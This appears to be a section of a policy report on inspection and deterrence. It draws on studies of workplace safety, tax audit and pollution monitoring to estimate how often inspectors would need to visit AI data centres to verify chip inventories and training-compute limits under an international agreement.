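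The study was close to a randomised trial, but the researchers didn't have the list from which the regulator had drawn its firms, so they had to pick the comparison group themselves. For this reason, the US Department of Labor classed the design as non-experimental and rated the evidence as moderate.

Random selection in a federal inspection programme provided a better test. Each year, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) listed workplaces with high injury rates, and local offices that couldn't inspect their whole list used software to choose from it at random. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) found in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* that each inspection led, on average, to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%.

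The study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports a smaller effect in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. In the analysis that the researchers had specified in advance, which covered 13,251 workplaces, each inspection reduced serious injuries by 4%, or 0.8 injuries, over four years. The result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

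Much of the gap between 4% and 9% arises because inspectors later visited some workplaces that had lost the lottery. In the online appendix, Johnson and colleagues show that after four years inspectors had visited 78% of the workplaces the software had chosen and 28% of the others. So only about half of the chosen workplaces had a visit because of the lottery. The chosen workplaces had 3.8% fewer serious injuries than the rest, and if half of them account for the whole difference, an inspection reduces injuries by nearly 8%. The 4% figure doesn't correct for the later visits. The correction seems right, but it magnifies the uncertainty along with the effect.

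At about $3,400 per inspection, OSHA spent between $1,400 and $4,250 for each serious injury avoided, depending on which estimate is correct.

Even the higher estimate is weak evidence about deterring a government. Most employers don't want accidents, and Levine mentions as one possible reason for the improvement that an inspector may point out a hazard the owner had overlooked. He estimates that an inspection in California saved employers and their insurers $98,000 to $197,000 over five years, so many firms may have gained by complying once they knew what to fix. A government that has built a secret enrichment plant already knows about the violation, so an inspector can't improve compliance by pointing it out.

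### Threats that nobody hears about

To deter violations, inspections must also affect places that inspectors don't visit. The federal programme allowed a test of this because it listed only workplaces whose injury rates exceeded a cutoff. Workplaces just above the main cutoff were 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected that year or the next than those just below it. Johnson and colleagues looked only at workplaces that the software had not selected. If the threat of an inspection had made managers more careful, workplaces above the cutoff should have become safer.

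Serious injuries the following year were the same on both sides of the cutoff, but the margin of error is about 12% in either direction. Tests at the cutoff for a second, lower-priority list also showed no effect.

This is weak evidence against the theory of deterrence, because OSHA did not tell workplaces that they were on the list until an inspector arrived unannounced. Managers were also unlikely to work it out themselves, since the cutoffs usually changed each year and depended on injury rates from two years earlier. This may also be why the researchers found no sign that firms had adjusted their reported injuries to stay just below a cutoff.

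*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes a Danish experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 people who filed income tax returns. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and deliberately did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. Kleven and colleagues found that the letters increased the income people reported themselves, and that letters stating a higher audit probability had a larger effect.

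The two results are compatible if a higher chance of inspection deters only those who know about it. This supports inspector leadership, in which the inspector announces its strategy in advance. A treaty inspectorate that doubled its visit rate in secret might catch more violations, but it would prevent few until governments noticed.

Danish taxpayers also responded gradually as the audit probability rose, whereas a single inspectee in the models switches from violating to complying at one threshold. Taxpayers differ in what they could gain and how much they fear a penalty, so each increase deters a few more of them. The same may be true of a group of states, in which case the inspectorate would have less need to estimate any one threshold exactly.

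People who had been audited also reported more income the next year. The researchers conclude that they now thought detection was more likely. Under a fixed quota of visits, a visit makes detection seem less likely to an inspectee who calculates the odds, because fewer visits remain.

Taxpayers, however, are in a weaker position than states. They can't refuse an auditor entry as a state can refuse inspectors, and the authority that finds a violation can also demand payment. A letter announcing more frequent visits would probably do less to deter a government that expected its allies to block sanctions.

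#### Income that somebody else reports

In the Danish data, evasion varied more with who reported the income than with audit rates. In *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, the 2010 version of the paper, the evasion rate was 37% for income that only taxpayers reported and 0.3% for income that a third party, such as an employer, also reported to the authorities. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so the overall evasion rate was about 2%.

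*Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, says the researchers attribute the low rate more to these reports than to any moral reluctance to cheat. People seldom hide a wage their employer has already declared.

The IAEA relies on the same principle when it compares one state's reported exports of nuclear equipment with another state's declarations. The Danish figures suggest that such cross-checks could deter more violations than extra visits would, but they work only if the two parties don't collude. Collusion is more likely in the nuclear case, because a supplier of secret equipment has good reason to hide the sale, whereas an employer has little reason to help thousands of workers evade tax.

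### More visits with weak consequences

For an experiment reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues persuaded an environmental regulator in India to double the inspection rate for one group of industrial plants and to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

The researchers suspect poor targeting, because the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose itself. This would matter a lot if the regulator kept its serious sanctions for the worst offenders, because a plant caught in a moderate violation would then face little penalty.

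Extra visits can fail in such a case if they leave the detection probability below the deterrence threshold. If the penalty is a quarter of the gain from violation, the threshold is 80%, so raising the detection probability from 20% to 40% leaves violation profitable. If the penalty is twice the gain, the threshold is 33%, and the same increase deters violation.

A single visit had a clear effect in California while twice as many visits achieved little in India, probably because of what compliance costs. A firm that removes a hazard saves money on injuries, but a plant that cleans its emissions pays for a benefit that goes mostly to its neighbours. A government that wants a bomb is in a position similar to the Indian plant's, but has much more to gain from breaking the rules.

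The quality of checks can matter more than their number. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examined the outside auditors who measured emissions at Indian plants. The auditors systematically reported figures just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were typically higher. When an experiment changed their incentives, the auditors reported more truthfully and the plants cut their pollution.

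In the models' terms, the reform raised the detection probability per visit, 1−β, from a very low level. An auditor who always reports compliance has a detection probability of zero, however many audits they do. International inspectors are less exposed to this pressure than local auditors, but an inspectorate that relied on a company hired by the inspectee would have to worry about it.

### Random or targeted visits

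According to Duflo and colleagues, when the Indian regulator chose which plants to inspect, half received fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. In simulations from a model the researchers fitted to the experiment, inspections targeted by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

The American research supports the same conclusion. OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee each year, and OSHA tends to choose those with bad injury records. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), by the same researchers as the federal study, explains that a bad record doesn't guarantee that a workplace is dangerous today, or that a visit would make it safer. It estimates that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by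 using machine learning to predict where a visit would help most. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

Johnson and colleagues checked this with data that OSHA would have had at the time. They trained their models on the target lists from 2001 to 2006, applied them to the lists from 2007 to 2010, and found similar benefits.

Both studies compare equal visit rates with unequal ones, so they don't contradict the advice to inspect at random. In the inspection models, unequal rates are also better when a violation is more tempting at one site than another. The inspector should still choose the day at random, and often the site as well.

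Targeting is riskier against an inspectee that can change how suspicious it looks. Suppose a regulator has 100 visits a year for 100 plants, ten of which are extreme polluters. It visits each of the 20 plants it regards as suspicious four times and divides the remaining 20 visits among the other 80. The last row of the table assumes that the extreme polluters have learned what makes a plant look suspicious.

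| Policy | Extreme polluters among the suspicious plants | Visits to extreme polluters |
|---|---|---|
| Equal visit rates | – | 10 |
| Targeted visits | 6 of 10 | 25 |
| Targeted visits, polluters have adapted | 0 of 10 | 2.5 |

Targeting is two and a half times as effective as equal inspection rates when signals are honest, but only a quarter as effective once the polluters adapt.

Duflo and colleagues note that the Indian regulator's information was already poor. The OSHA estimates assume that workplaces won't change their behavior if OSHA selects them for inspection in a new way, which is plausible because they responded so little to the old way. Governments read the rules much more closely than workplaces do, so for a treaty it seems sensible to target only some of the visits and to keep a minimum rate of random visits at every site, high enough to deter a violator that looks innocent.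 Inspectors can then target the extra visits using signals that are hard to fake.

### Pollution on days without monitoring

Under the US Clean Air Act, many stations that measure airborne particles operate only one day in six. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes each year's schedule in advance, so anyone who wants to pollute while the monitors are off can look up which days those are.

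*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite images from 2001 to 2013, because ground stations can't measure pollution on the days they are off. Near stations on the six-day cycle, particulate pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on unmonitored ones, which is about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Little else follows a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is the most plausible cause. There was no such gap around stations that measured every day, and the gap disappeared where the EPA retired a station.

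The gap was small on average but much larger when the stakes were high. A county that exceeds the federal limit faces stricter rules for its factories and may lose road funding. The gap grew to more than 7% when a county's recent readings had come close to the limit, but was almost zero when the same county's air had recently been clean.

Local governments seem to have played a part. Across 346 cities and metropolitan areas, public warnings asking people to pollute less on bad days were 10% more likely when the monitors were running. Large gaps were also more common in areas with many makers of wood products, which often run below full capacity and so may find it easier to cut back for a day.

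Zou found that polluters cut their emissions on monitored days and did not seem to make up for it by polluting more on the others. The schedule thus improved the air one day in six, and the EPA's readings understated pollution on the other five.

In this case, a county's readings depended on many factories and drivers, who could coordinate only loosely. A single operator that can pause a violation with one decision would probably respond more strongly. Airborne particles disperse quickly enough for a polluter to look clean by the next monitored day, much like the evidence at the plant whose traces last 15 days.

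OSHA's experience differs because firms could not foresee its cutoffs, while the EPA published its monitoring dates online. The EPA chose a fixed cycle partly to avoid the administrative costs of a random one. Daily monitoring would remove the gap, but by the EPA's 1993 figures it costs about $41,000 a year per station, compared with $21,000 for monitoring one day in six. A random schedule with the same number of monitored days could remove the gap for less than daily monitoring, if the technicians who change the filters don't tell the city when they are coming.

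## What a visit to an AI data centre could find

Violations at an AI data centre differ in how long they stay detectable. Removed chips, like stolen plutonium, are still missing months later. A forbidden computation may leave nothing behind once it ends, much as soot clears from the air by the next monitored day. No treaty inspectorate visits such sites yet, so the evidence on what inspectors could find comes from proposals, US export controls and a few laboratory tests.

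### Three rules to check

The chips in question are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which data centres link together by the thousand. Developers use them to *train* an AI model, which means calculating the billions of numbers, called *weights*, that make up the model. They also use them to run finished models for customers. An agreement might contain three kinds of rule:

- Declared chips stay at the declared site.
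- No training run uses more than an agreed number of arithmetic operations. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations.
- The work that an operator declares is the work its chips really do.

| Violation | What a visit could find | How long the evidence lasts without special records |
|---|---|---|
| Chips have left the site | A gap in the inventory | As long as the chips are away |
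| A training run exceeds the limit | The run itself, its logs or stored weights | Until the run ends and someone deletes the files |
| Chips do undeclared work | Work that doesn't match the declaration | Often only while the work is running |

A visit to a declared site reveals little about chips at a secret one, as the IAEA learned at Tuwaitha. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) looks for secret sites by accounting for electricity across a national grid, but it does not cover sites that generate their own power.

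### Missing chips stay missing

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how a chip count could work. Before the visit, the company would send its export licence, a map of the racks and a list of serial numbers. At the site, inspectors would compare the list with a random sample of chips, check that the equipment works and look for altered labels. A glance at the racks isn't enough, because an inspection could be staged. A 2026 indictment alleges that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro did this to hide smuggling.

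Inspectors can sample chips the same way they sample seals on fuel casks. If 1% of the chips are missing, 300 random checks give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. If only 0.1% are missing, they need 3,000 checks for the same chance. These numbers are almost the same for a site with 100,000 chips as for one with a million.

Missing chips suit the models of detection time well. They can do forbidden work every day they are away, so the violator's gain grows until somebody notices. If the violator wants them for one large training run, there is also a critical time. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, credits an H100, an older chip from Nvidia, with 10^15 operations per second. At that speed, a run of 10^26 operations would take this long:

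| H100 chips | At full speed | At 40% of full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 years | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 116 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 12 days | 29 days |

If 10,000 chips disappeared just after a yearly stocktaking, the run could finish before the next stocktaking, even at the slower speed. Newer chips would shorten all these times.

Inspectors who count chips also need a reliable list to check the racks against. The US agency that enforces export controls mostly knows how many chips companies have shipped to a customer over the years, not how many the customer has now. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective but too costly for routine use, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. One cheaper method is to ask the owner to send in a particular chip within 24 to 48 hours. Another is to measure how quickly a chip responds to signals from servers at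 known locations, which gives its maximum distance from each server.

Chip counts can start without new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately. The cameras would cover the time between counts.

### A training run can disappear

A forbidden training run is harder to find because it uses the same chips as a permitted one. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) listed what inspectors at a data centre could examine, including the chips' activity logs, records of training runs and signs of tampering. They thought inspectors would probably need chips that keep activity logs to detect unauthorised training at all.

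Without such logs, the evidence window L is little more than the length of the run. The window is shorter at larger sites because more chips finish the work sooner. At a site with 100,000 H100 chips, inspectors would have between 12 and 29 days to catch a run of 10^26 operations. This is close to Dresher's game, where a visit must coincide with the violation to catch it.

Shavit's proposal would lengthen the window. The chips' built-in software would copy the weights in memory at random moments, about once every ten days. It would record a *hash* of each copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The operator would have to keep the copies, the training data and the settings. Later, an inspector would pick chips at random, check them for tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the operator would have to show which training run produced the weights.

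The number of chips to inspect depends on the chance that a chip was used after the run passed the limit and the chance that it recorded a hash while in use. Suppose the limit is 10^25 operations and an operator with 100,000 H100 chips carries out a run of twice that size. Hashes from the first half don't prove a violation, because the run was still within the limit. If the second half takes 30 days, it occupies about 3,900 chips at full speed, or 3.9% of the total. Each of these has a 95% chance of having recorded at least one hash in that time. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 3.7% chance of containing the evidence, and checking 62 chips every 30 days gives a 90% chance of finding it.

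Shavit estimated that ten million faster chips around the world would require 232,000 checks a year. At 1,000 checks per inspector, this would take about 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021.

Longer-lasting evidence doesn't make detection faster, though. An inspector may read the hashes ten months after the run ended, and by then the developer has the model. Shavit notes that once a model is trained, people can copy its weights undetectably and use them on far fewer chips. Logs that reveal a finished run can still deter it through the threat of a penalty, but the developer keeps the model, like the state in the earlier example that faces sanctions but keeps its weapon.

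### Is the declared work the real work?

Scher and Thiergart propose *compute accounting*, in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips have done and inspectors check that it is correct. The operator then has to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

At large sites, a small gap in the operator's records of its computing could hide a large run. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 28 million H100-hours at full speed. A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year, so the run would use only 3.2% of them. To rule it out, the operator must account for almost 97% of its computing.

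Inspectors can install and guard power meters outside the chips, which makes the meters look promising, but they measure energy, and the same energy can correspond to very different amounts of computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, used measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips to calculate how much hidden computing a power record can't rule out. In the worst case, the hidden computing could equal 116% of the machine's capacity for the declared type of arithmetic. The figure can exceed 100% because the chips can do some other types of arithmetic faster.

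If the verifier could also re-run the declared work under known conditions, the figure fell to 5.9% in the most favourable case. This large improvement may still not be enough. If the same share applied to a site with 100,000 H100 chips, it would leave room for almost two runs of 10^26 operations in a year.

The pattern of power use over time reveals more than the total. During training, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The same three researchers tested a detector for this rhythm on simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). It found at least 96% of training runs in five minutes if the operator did not try to hide them, with a false alarm probability of 1%. Against the best disguise they tried, it found at least 87% of runs over a day. Other machinery with a similar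 rhythm can set it off, and nobody has yet reported how it performs at a real data centre.

### Records that outlast the work

Inspectors can also lengthen the evidence window with *network taps*, devices that copy the data passing through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a design with taps on every link between the data centre and the outside world. The taps turn the traffic into hashes, which the inspectorate keeps, while the data stay with the operator.

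*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains how inspectors could use the hashes later. They pick some at random, and the operator has to enter the matching data into isolated computers at the site. These computers re-run the work and check whether it gives the same result and obeys the rules. If the data are missing or don't match the hash, the operator fails the check.

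Deleting a file therefore no longer helps a violator, because the hash shows that the data once existed. L becomes the length of time the agreement requires operators to keep their data. Inspectors can also recheck old records when better software becomes available.

Inspectors may need to check only a small sample of declarations. If 100 random checks are all clean, they can be 95% confident that less than 3% of all declarations are false. After 3,000 clean checks, the limit falls to 0.1%. If each check covers an equal share of a 100,000-chip site's computing over a year, 3% of that computing is roughly equal to a run of 10^26 operations, and 0.1% is about a thirtieth of such a run. The calculation assumes that inspectors always recognise a false declaration when they check it.

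#### What nobody has shown yet

Most of this equipment exists only as designs or early prototypes. Taps at the edge of a data centre record what goes in and out, but they don't directly prevent hidden work inside. Cankaya lists several unsolved problems, including how to install the taps securely and how to power them. Cankaya considers tamper-evident seals helpful but insufficient against a capable government, so guards, cameras or sensors would also have to watch the equipment.

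Shavit's logs have similar gaps. Companies had sold hundreds of thousands of chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features. The built-in software also can't easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt for now.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that states could get around both on-chip features and external monitoring devices until research makes substantial progress. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after a few years of serious work. One of their schemes needs special hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have verified.

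For now, it seems safest to assume that the evidence of a training run lasts about as long as the run. Keeping that evidence available for a year or more is a reasonable goal for the equipment, but an inspectorate shouldn't rely on this when planning visits until someone has tested the equipment against a determined opponent.

### What visits would be for

The proposals discuss what to check in much more detail than how often to visit. Wasil and colleagues describe periodic visits, challenge inspections and continuous monitoring by inspectors who stay at the site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require continuous on-site verification of how declared clusters use their chips.

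There is a precedent for stationing inspectors at a site permanently. Under the INF Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose routine inspections only at the most important AI sites. Inspectors would visit other sites after a request or an anomaly. Some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, because governments are often unwilling to accuse a violator with powerful allies.

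Baker and colleagues also count cameras at data centres and inspections for undeclared clusters among the less robust supplements to their main methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable today, but labour-intensive and unable to monitor a site continuously.

In Cankaya's system, inspectors would spend much of their time checking the monitoring equipment. Sensors and guards would continuously watch the cables, the building's perimeter and everyone who enters. Inspectors would examine random samples of the optical parts, sensors and seals. This could make visits more useful, because a damaged seal or an altered tap can remain visible long after the unrecorded work has ended.

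Finding people to carry out these inspections may be difficult. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### False alarms from honest operators

Counting chips is harder than counting fuel assemblies because chips break and get replaced. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs in which the operator replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year.

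If the operator updates its list every month, about 19 entries are out of date on average, and a sample of 300 chips has a 5% chance of including at least one. If it updates the list only twice a year, the chance rises to 29%. Repair records should explain most of these mismatches, so frequent updates and good paperwork would make these false alarms easy to resolve.

Monitoring devices could produce far more alarms. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the electric current of one GPU during declared work and then looked for deviations from that pattern. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in the test, usually within seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate, but if each chip at a 100,000-chip site raised one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than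 11,000 an hour. Even one alarm per chip per year would mean 274 a day.

Honest mistakes in a declaration can be worse than random errors. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings that defined permitted work, and set the alarm limit without it, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. In a smaller test that used a few minutes of recordings of one task from a single day, the monitor flagged 29% of the same task on other days. Inspectors would therefore have to record every permitted type of work, over several days, before they could trust an alarm.

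Re-run work may not match the original even when the operator is honest. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the result can depend on how many requests the chip was handling at the time. An operator that didn't record this may be unable to reproduce its own output exactly. A stray particle from space can also flip a bit in memory. If inspectors re-ran 3,000 pieces of honestly reported work a day and one in 10,000 failed to match, they would have about 110 false alarms a year.

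#### Fault or violation?

Inspectors can't tell from a failed hash alone whether the cause was cheating or a malfunction. Cankaya calls this the *attribution problem*. The checks lose much of their deterrent effect if an operator can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every malfunction as cheating.

Doubt about the cause lowers the effective detection probability in the deterrence formula. Suppose inspectors notice 80% of violations, but the operator can pass off half of these as faults and keep its gain. The effective detection probability is then 40%. That is enough if the penalty is twice the gain, which puts the threshold at 33%, but too low if the penalty equals the gain, which puts it at 50%.

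Kimpson suggests investigating an alarm first, as the IAEA does. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system first to learn its usual false alarms, and to agree on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of either error or malice. Knowing the normal fault rate would help inspectors judge a series of failures. One failed hash proves very little, but an operator would struggle to explain fifty in a month at a site that normally has two.

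## How often AI compute sites would need to be visited

The visit rate that would deter violations at a data centre depends on the deterrence threshold and the chance that inspectors come while there is something to find. Nobody has measured either for AI sites, so the figures below are illustrative and are better for comparing policies than for planning inspections.

### From an evidence window to a visit rate

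Suppose visits to a site come at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and past visits don't help predict the next one. A violation leaves evidence for L years, counting both the time it lasts and the time its traces remain. Each visit during that window finds the evidence with probability q, so the average number of successful visits in the window is λqL. For independent events at a constant rate, the chance of having none is e to the power of minus that average. Therefore

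detection probability = 1 − e^(−λqL).

With two visits a year, a 45-day window and visits that never miss a violation, the chance of detection is 22%, the same as in the earlier calculation with daily draws.

Compliance pays better if the detection probability exceeds d/(b+d), where d is the gain from an undetected violation and b the penalty for a detected one. So e^(−λqL) has to be smaller than b/(b+d). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

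λ > ln(1 + d/b) / (qL).

If a visit finds the evidence half the time and the evidence lasts three months, qL is 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.125.

| Gain as a multiple of the penalty | Detection probability needed | Visits needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 91% | 19 |

An inspectorate that ignored gains and penalties and simply aimed for 90% detection would need about 18 visits.

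An inspectorate can test its instruments but can't measure how much a government wants a forbidden model. Fortunately, because of the logarithm, mistakes about the government's motives matter less when the gain is large. If the gain is 20 times the penalty instead of 10, the site needs 24 visits instead of 19. A mistake about q or L has a proportional effect. If the evidence lasts six weeks instead of three months, every figure in the last column doubles.

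A heavier penalty also reduces the number of visits needed, but the formula leaves out its effect on whether developers join the agreement. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, which models the incentives of AI developers, treats joining an agreement and following its rules as separate decisions. A larger fine deters cheating but may discourage developers from joining, while better detection deters cheating without this effect.

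### Keeping evidence instead of adding visits

The next table keeps q at 50% and varies the evidence window. Twelve days is how long 100,000 H100 chips running at full speed would need for a training run of 10^26 operations.

| Evidence window | Visits a year if the gain is a tenth of the penalty | If they are equal | If the gain is ten times the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days | 5.8 | 42 | 146 |
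| 1 month | 2.3 | 17 | 58 |
| 3 months | 0.8 | 5.5 | 19 |
| 1 year | 0.2 | 1.4 | 4.8 |

Requiring operators to keep tamper-proof records for a year can therefore replace more than 90% of visits if the evidence would otherwise last only a month. For most sites, this seems a better use of effort than hiring more inspectors, once the recording equipment works.

Checking records saves fewer visits than it seems to, because a developer caught months after a run still has the model. Suppose the sanctions cost the developer twice what the model is worth. If inspectors can catch a three-month run only while it is under way, they need 3.2 visits a year. If they rely instead on records that last a year, the developer's net loss if caught only equals its gain if not caught, and they need 1.4 visits a year. But if the sanctions cost no more than the model is worth, late detection does not deter the developer,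 however long the records last.

#### The price of unpredictable visits

Random visits are less efficient than evenly spaced ones when the evidence lasts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contains a similar calculation for audits of companies that handle personal data. An auditor examines 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a deficiency in a control they examine 80% of the time. One audit has a 32% chance of catching a particular deficiency, and three yearly audits have a 69% chance. Random audits at the same average rate would have only a 62% chance, because some three-year periods would contain one audit or none.

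If evidence of a violation lasted exactly one month, inspectors who came on the first of every month would always get one chance to find it, and their 12 visits a year would achieve the 50% detection that takes 17 random ones. But an operator that could finish its work and remove the traces within three weeks could start on the second of the month without any risk of being caught. Seventeen random visits would still catch it almost 40% of the time.

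The data-governance paper recommends improving checks rather than adding auditors, partly because automated checks cost almost nothing to repeat. It also discusses an Indian rule that requires yearly independent audits of the most significant companies holding personal data. One random visit a year would be too few for most AI sites. With q at 50% and a three-month window, visits at that rate would detect 12% of violations, which would deter a violator only if the gain were less than about an eighth of the penalty. With a year of records, they would detect 39%.

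### Faster sites need more visits

An evidence window of months is too long for the largest data centres if the evidence disappears when the run ends. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates that Colossus 2 in Memphis has as much computing capacity as 1,475,000 H100 chips. At 40% of full speed, the whole site could complete 10^26 operations in 47 hours. With q at 50% and the gain equal to the penalty, the formula requires about 260 visits a year. If the operator used only a tenth of the chips for the forbidden run, the run would take 20 days, and 26 visits a year would be enough.

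Without preserved records, the number of visits a site needs is proportional to its computing speed, because a site that is twice as fast finishes a given run in half the time. The five largest sites on Epoch AI's list, which have a combined capacity equal to about 4.9 million H100 chips, would need around 850 visits a year between them, or seven if a year of reliable records were available.

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024. If the limit on training runs stayed the same, the required visit rate for the largest site would double at the same pace.

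Basing visits on computing speed would also mean far more visits for some countries than others. According to the same page, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. The formula would require 18 visits a year at Horinger and about 260 at Colossus 2. The same rule would apply to both, but an American government might find the result hard to accept.

### When one method of hiding defeats every visit

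The analysis so far treats each visit as an independent chance to find the violation. This is reasonable if inspectors miss it because they happened to check the wrong racks. It is much too optimistic if the operator has found a way to forge the records that inspectors read, because the forgery will probably fool them on the tenth visit as easily as on the first.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that the operator's method of hiding defeats every visit. Otherwise, each visit finds the violation five times in six. The average success rate of a single visit is still 50%, but the probability of detection is now

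0.6 × (1 − e^(−(5/6)λL)),

which never exceeds 60%, even with a visit every hour. Since 60% is the threshold for a gain of 1.5 times the penalty, no visit rate can deter a violator with more than that to gain. The table uses a three-month window.

| Gain as a multiple of the penalty | Visits a year if every visit is a fresh chance | Visits a year with a 60% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
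| 1 | 5.5 | 8.6 |
| 1.4 | 7.0 | 17 |
| 1.5 | 7.3 | no number is enough |
| 10 | 19 | no number is enough |

The ceiling matters little when a small chance of detection is enough, but it means that visits alone cannot deter violations when the temptation is greatest.

These figures also assume that the operator doesn't know whether its method will work. If it could test the method on a copy of the inspectors' equipment, it would go ahead only when it expected to succeed, and the visits would deter even less.

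An exercise could show whether there is a ceiling if inspectors visit the same hidden violation more than once. Both columns give a 50% success rate after one visit, so sending only one team to each test site wouldn't reveal the difference. After two visits by separate teams, at least one team should have found the violation 75% of the time if each visit has a fresh chance of success, but only 58% of the time if there is a ceiling.

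#### A second source of evidence

Inspectors can raise the ceiling on the chance of detection by adding a method that fails for different reasons. If each of two methods has a ceiling of 60% and their failures are independent, the combined ceiling is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84%. That could deter a violator whose gain is up to 5.25 times the penalty, compared with 1.5 times for one method alone.

In a working paper for RAND, an American research organisation, Baker and colleagues describe six such methods, which they consider largely independent. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices, one to record data passing between chips and the other to record measurements such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They think each method could verify compliance on its own if fully developed.

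Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need the least preparation, and inspectors could hold some of the interviews during their visits. It is unclear how well either method would work. Baker and colleagues note that the success of a whistleblower programme depends on how many people a violator needs and how loyal they are. In a government programme with few participants, the secrecy that stops staff from reporting a violation might also stop them from revealing it in an interview, so the two methods would not be independent.

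### If the violation happens somewhere else

More visits to declared sites don't help once a hidden site is the better option for the violator. Suppose that the gain and the penalty at a declared site are both 10, so that 5.5 visits a year remove the temptation there. A hidden site costs an extra 2 to build. An undetected violation at the hidden site is then worth 8, and a detected one costs 12. If the chance of finding the site is 20%, building it is worth

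0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 12 = 4

on average. The government therefore violates, but not where inspectors are looking. Visits to the declared site reduce its gain only until a violation there is also worth 4, which takes 2.9 visits a year. Beyond that, additional visits have no effect unless somebody raises the chance of finding hidden sites. That chance would have to exceed 40% to deter the government from building one.

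Whether 20% is too low or too high depends partly on the site's size. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* focuses on data centres of at least 50 to 100 megawatts because they are easier to spot in satellite images than smaller ones, which may be inside existing buildings. The images can show construction, cooling equipment and power supplies, but not the chips.

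A site below that size can still be dangerous. A 50-megawatt site with the ratio of computing capacity to power that Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 2 would have the capacity of about 59,000 H100 chips. At 40% of full speed, it would finish a run of 10^26 operations in seven weeks.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* indicates how much an open search finds. On 3 December 2026, the organisation estimated that its list covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. This share is not a detection probability, because the list leaves out most sites that opened before 2024 and most owners aren't trying to hide their sites. A government that was trying could copy features that already make sites hard to analyse. For example, Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet they can hold tens of thousands of its chips.

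For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would rely more on tracking chips from the factory than on searching for secret buildings. The supply chain is narrow, so inspectors could notice missing chips and suspect a hidden site before they know where it is.

#### Splitting a run between sites

Scher and Thiergart warn that a violator could also divide a large run among many data centres with about 5,000 chips each, so inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small centres.

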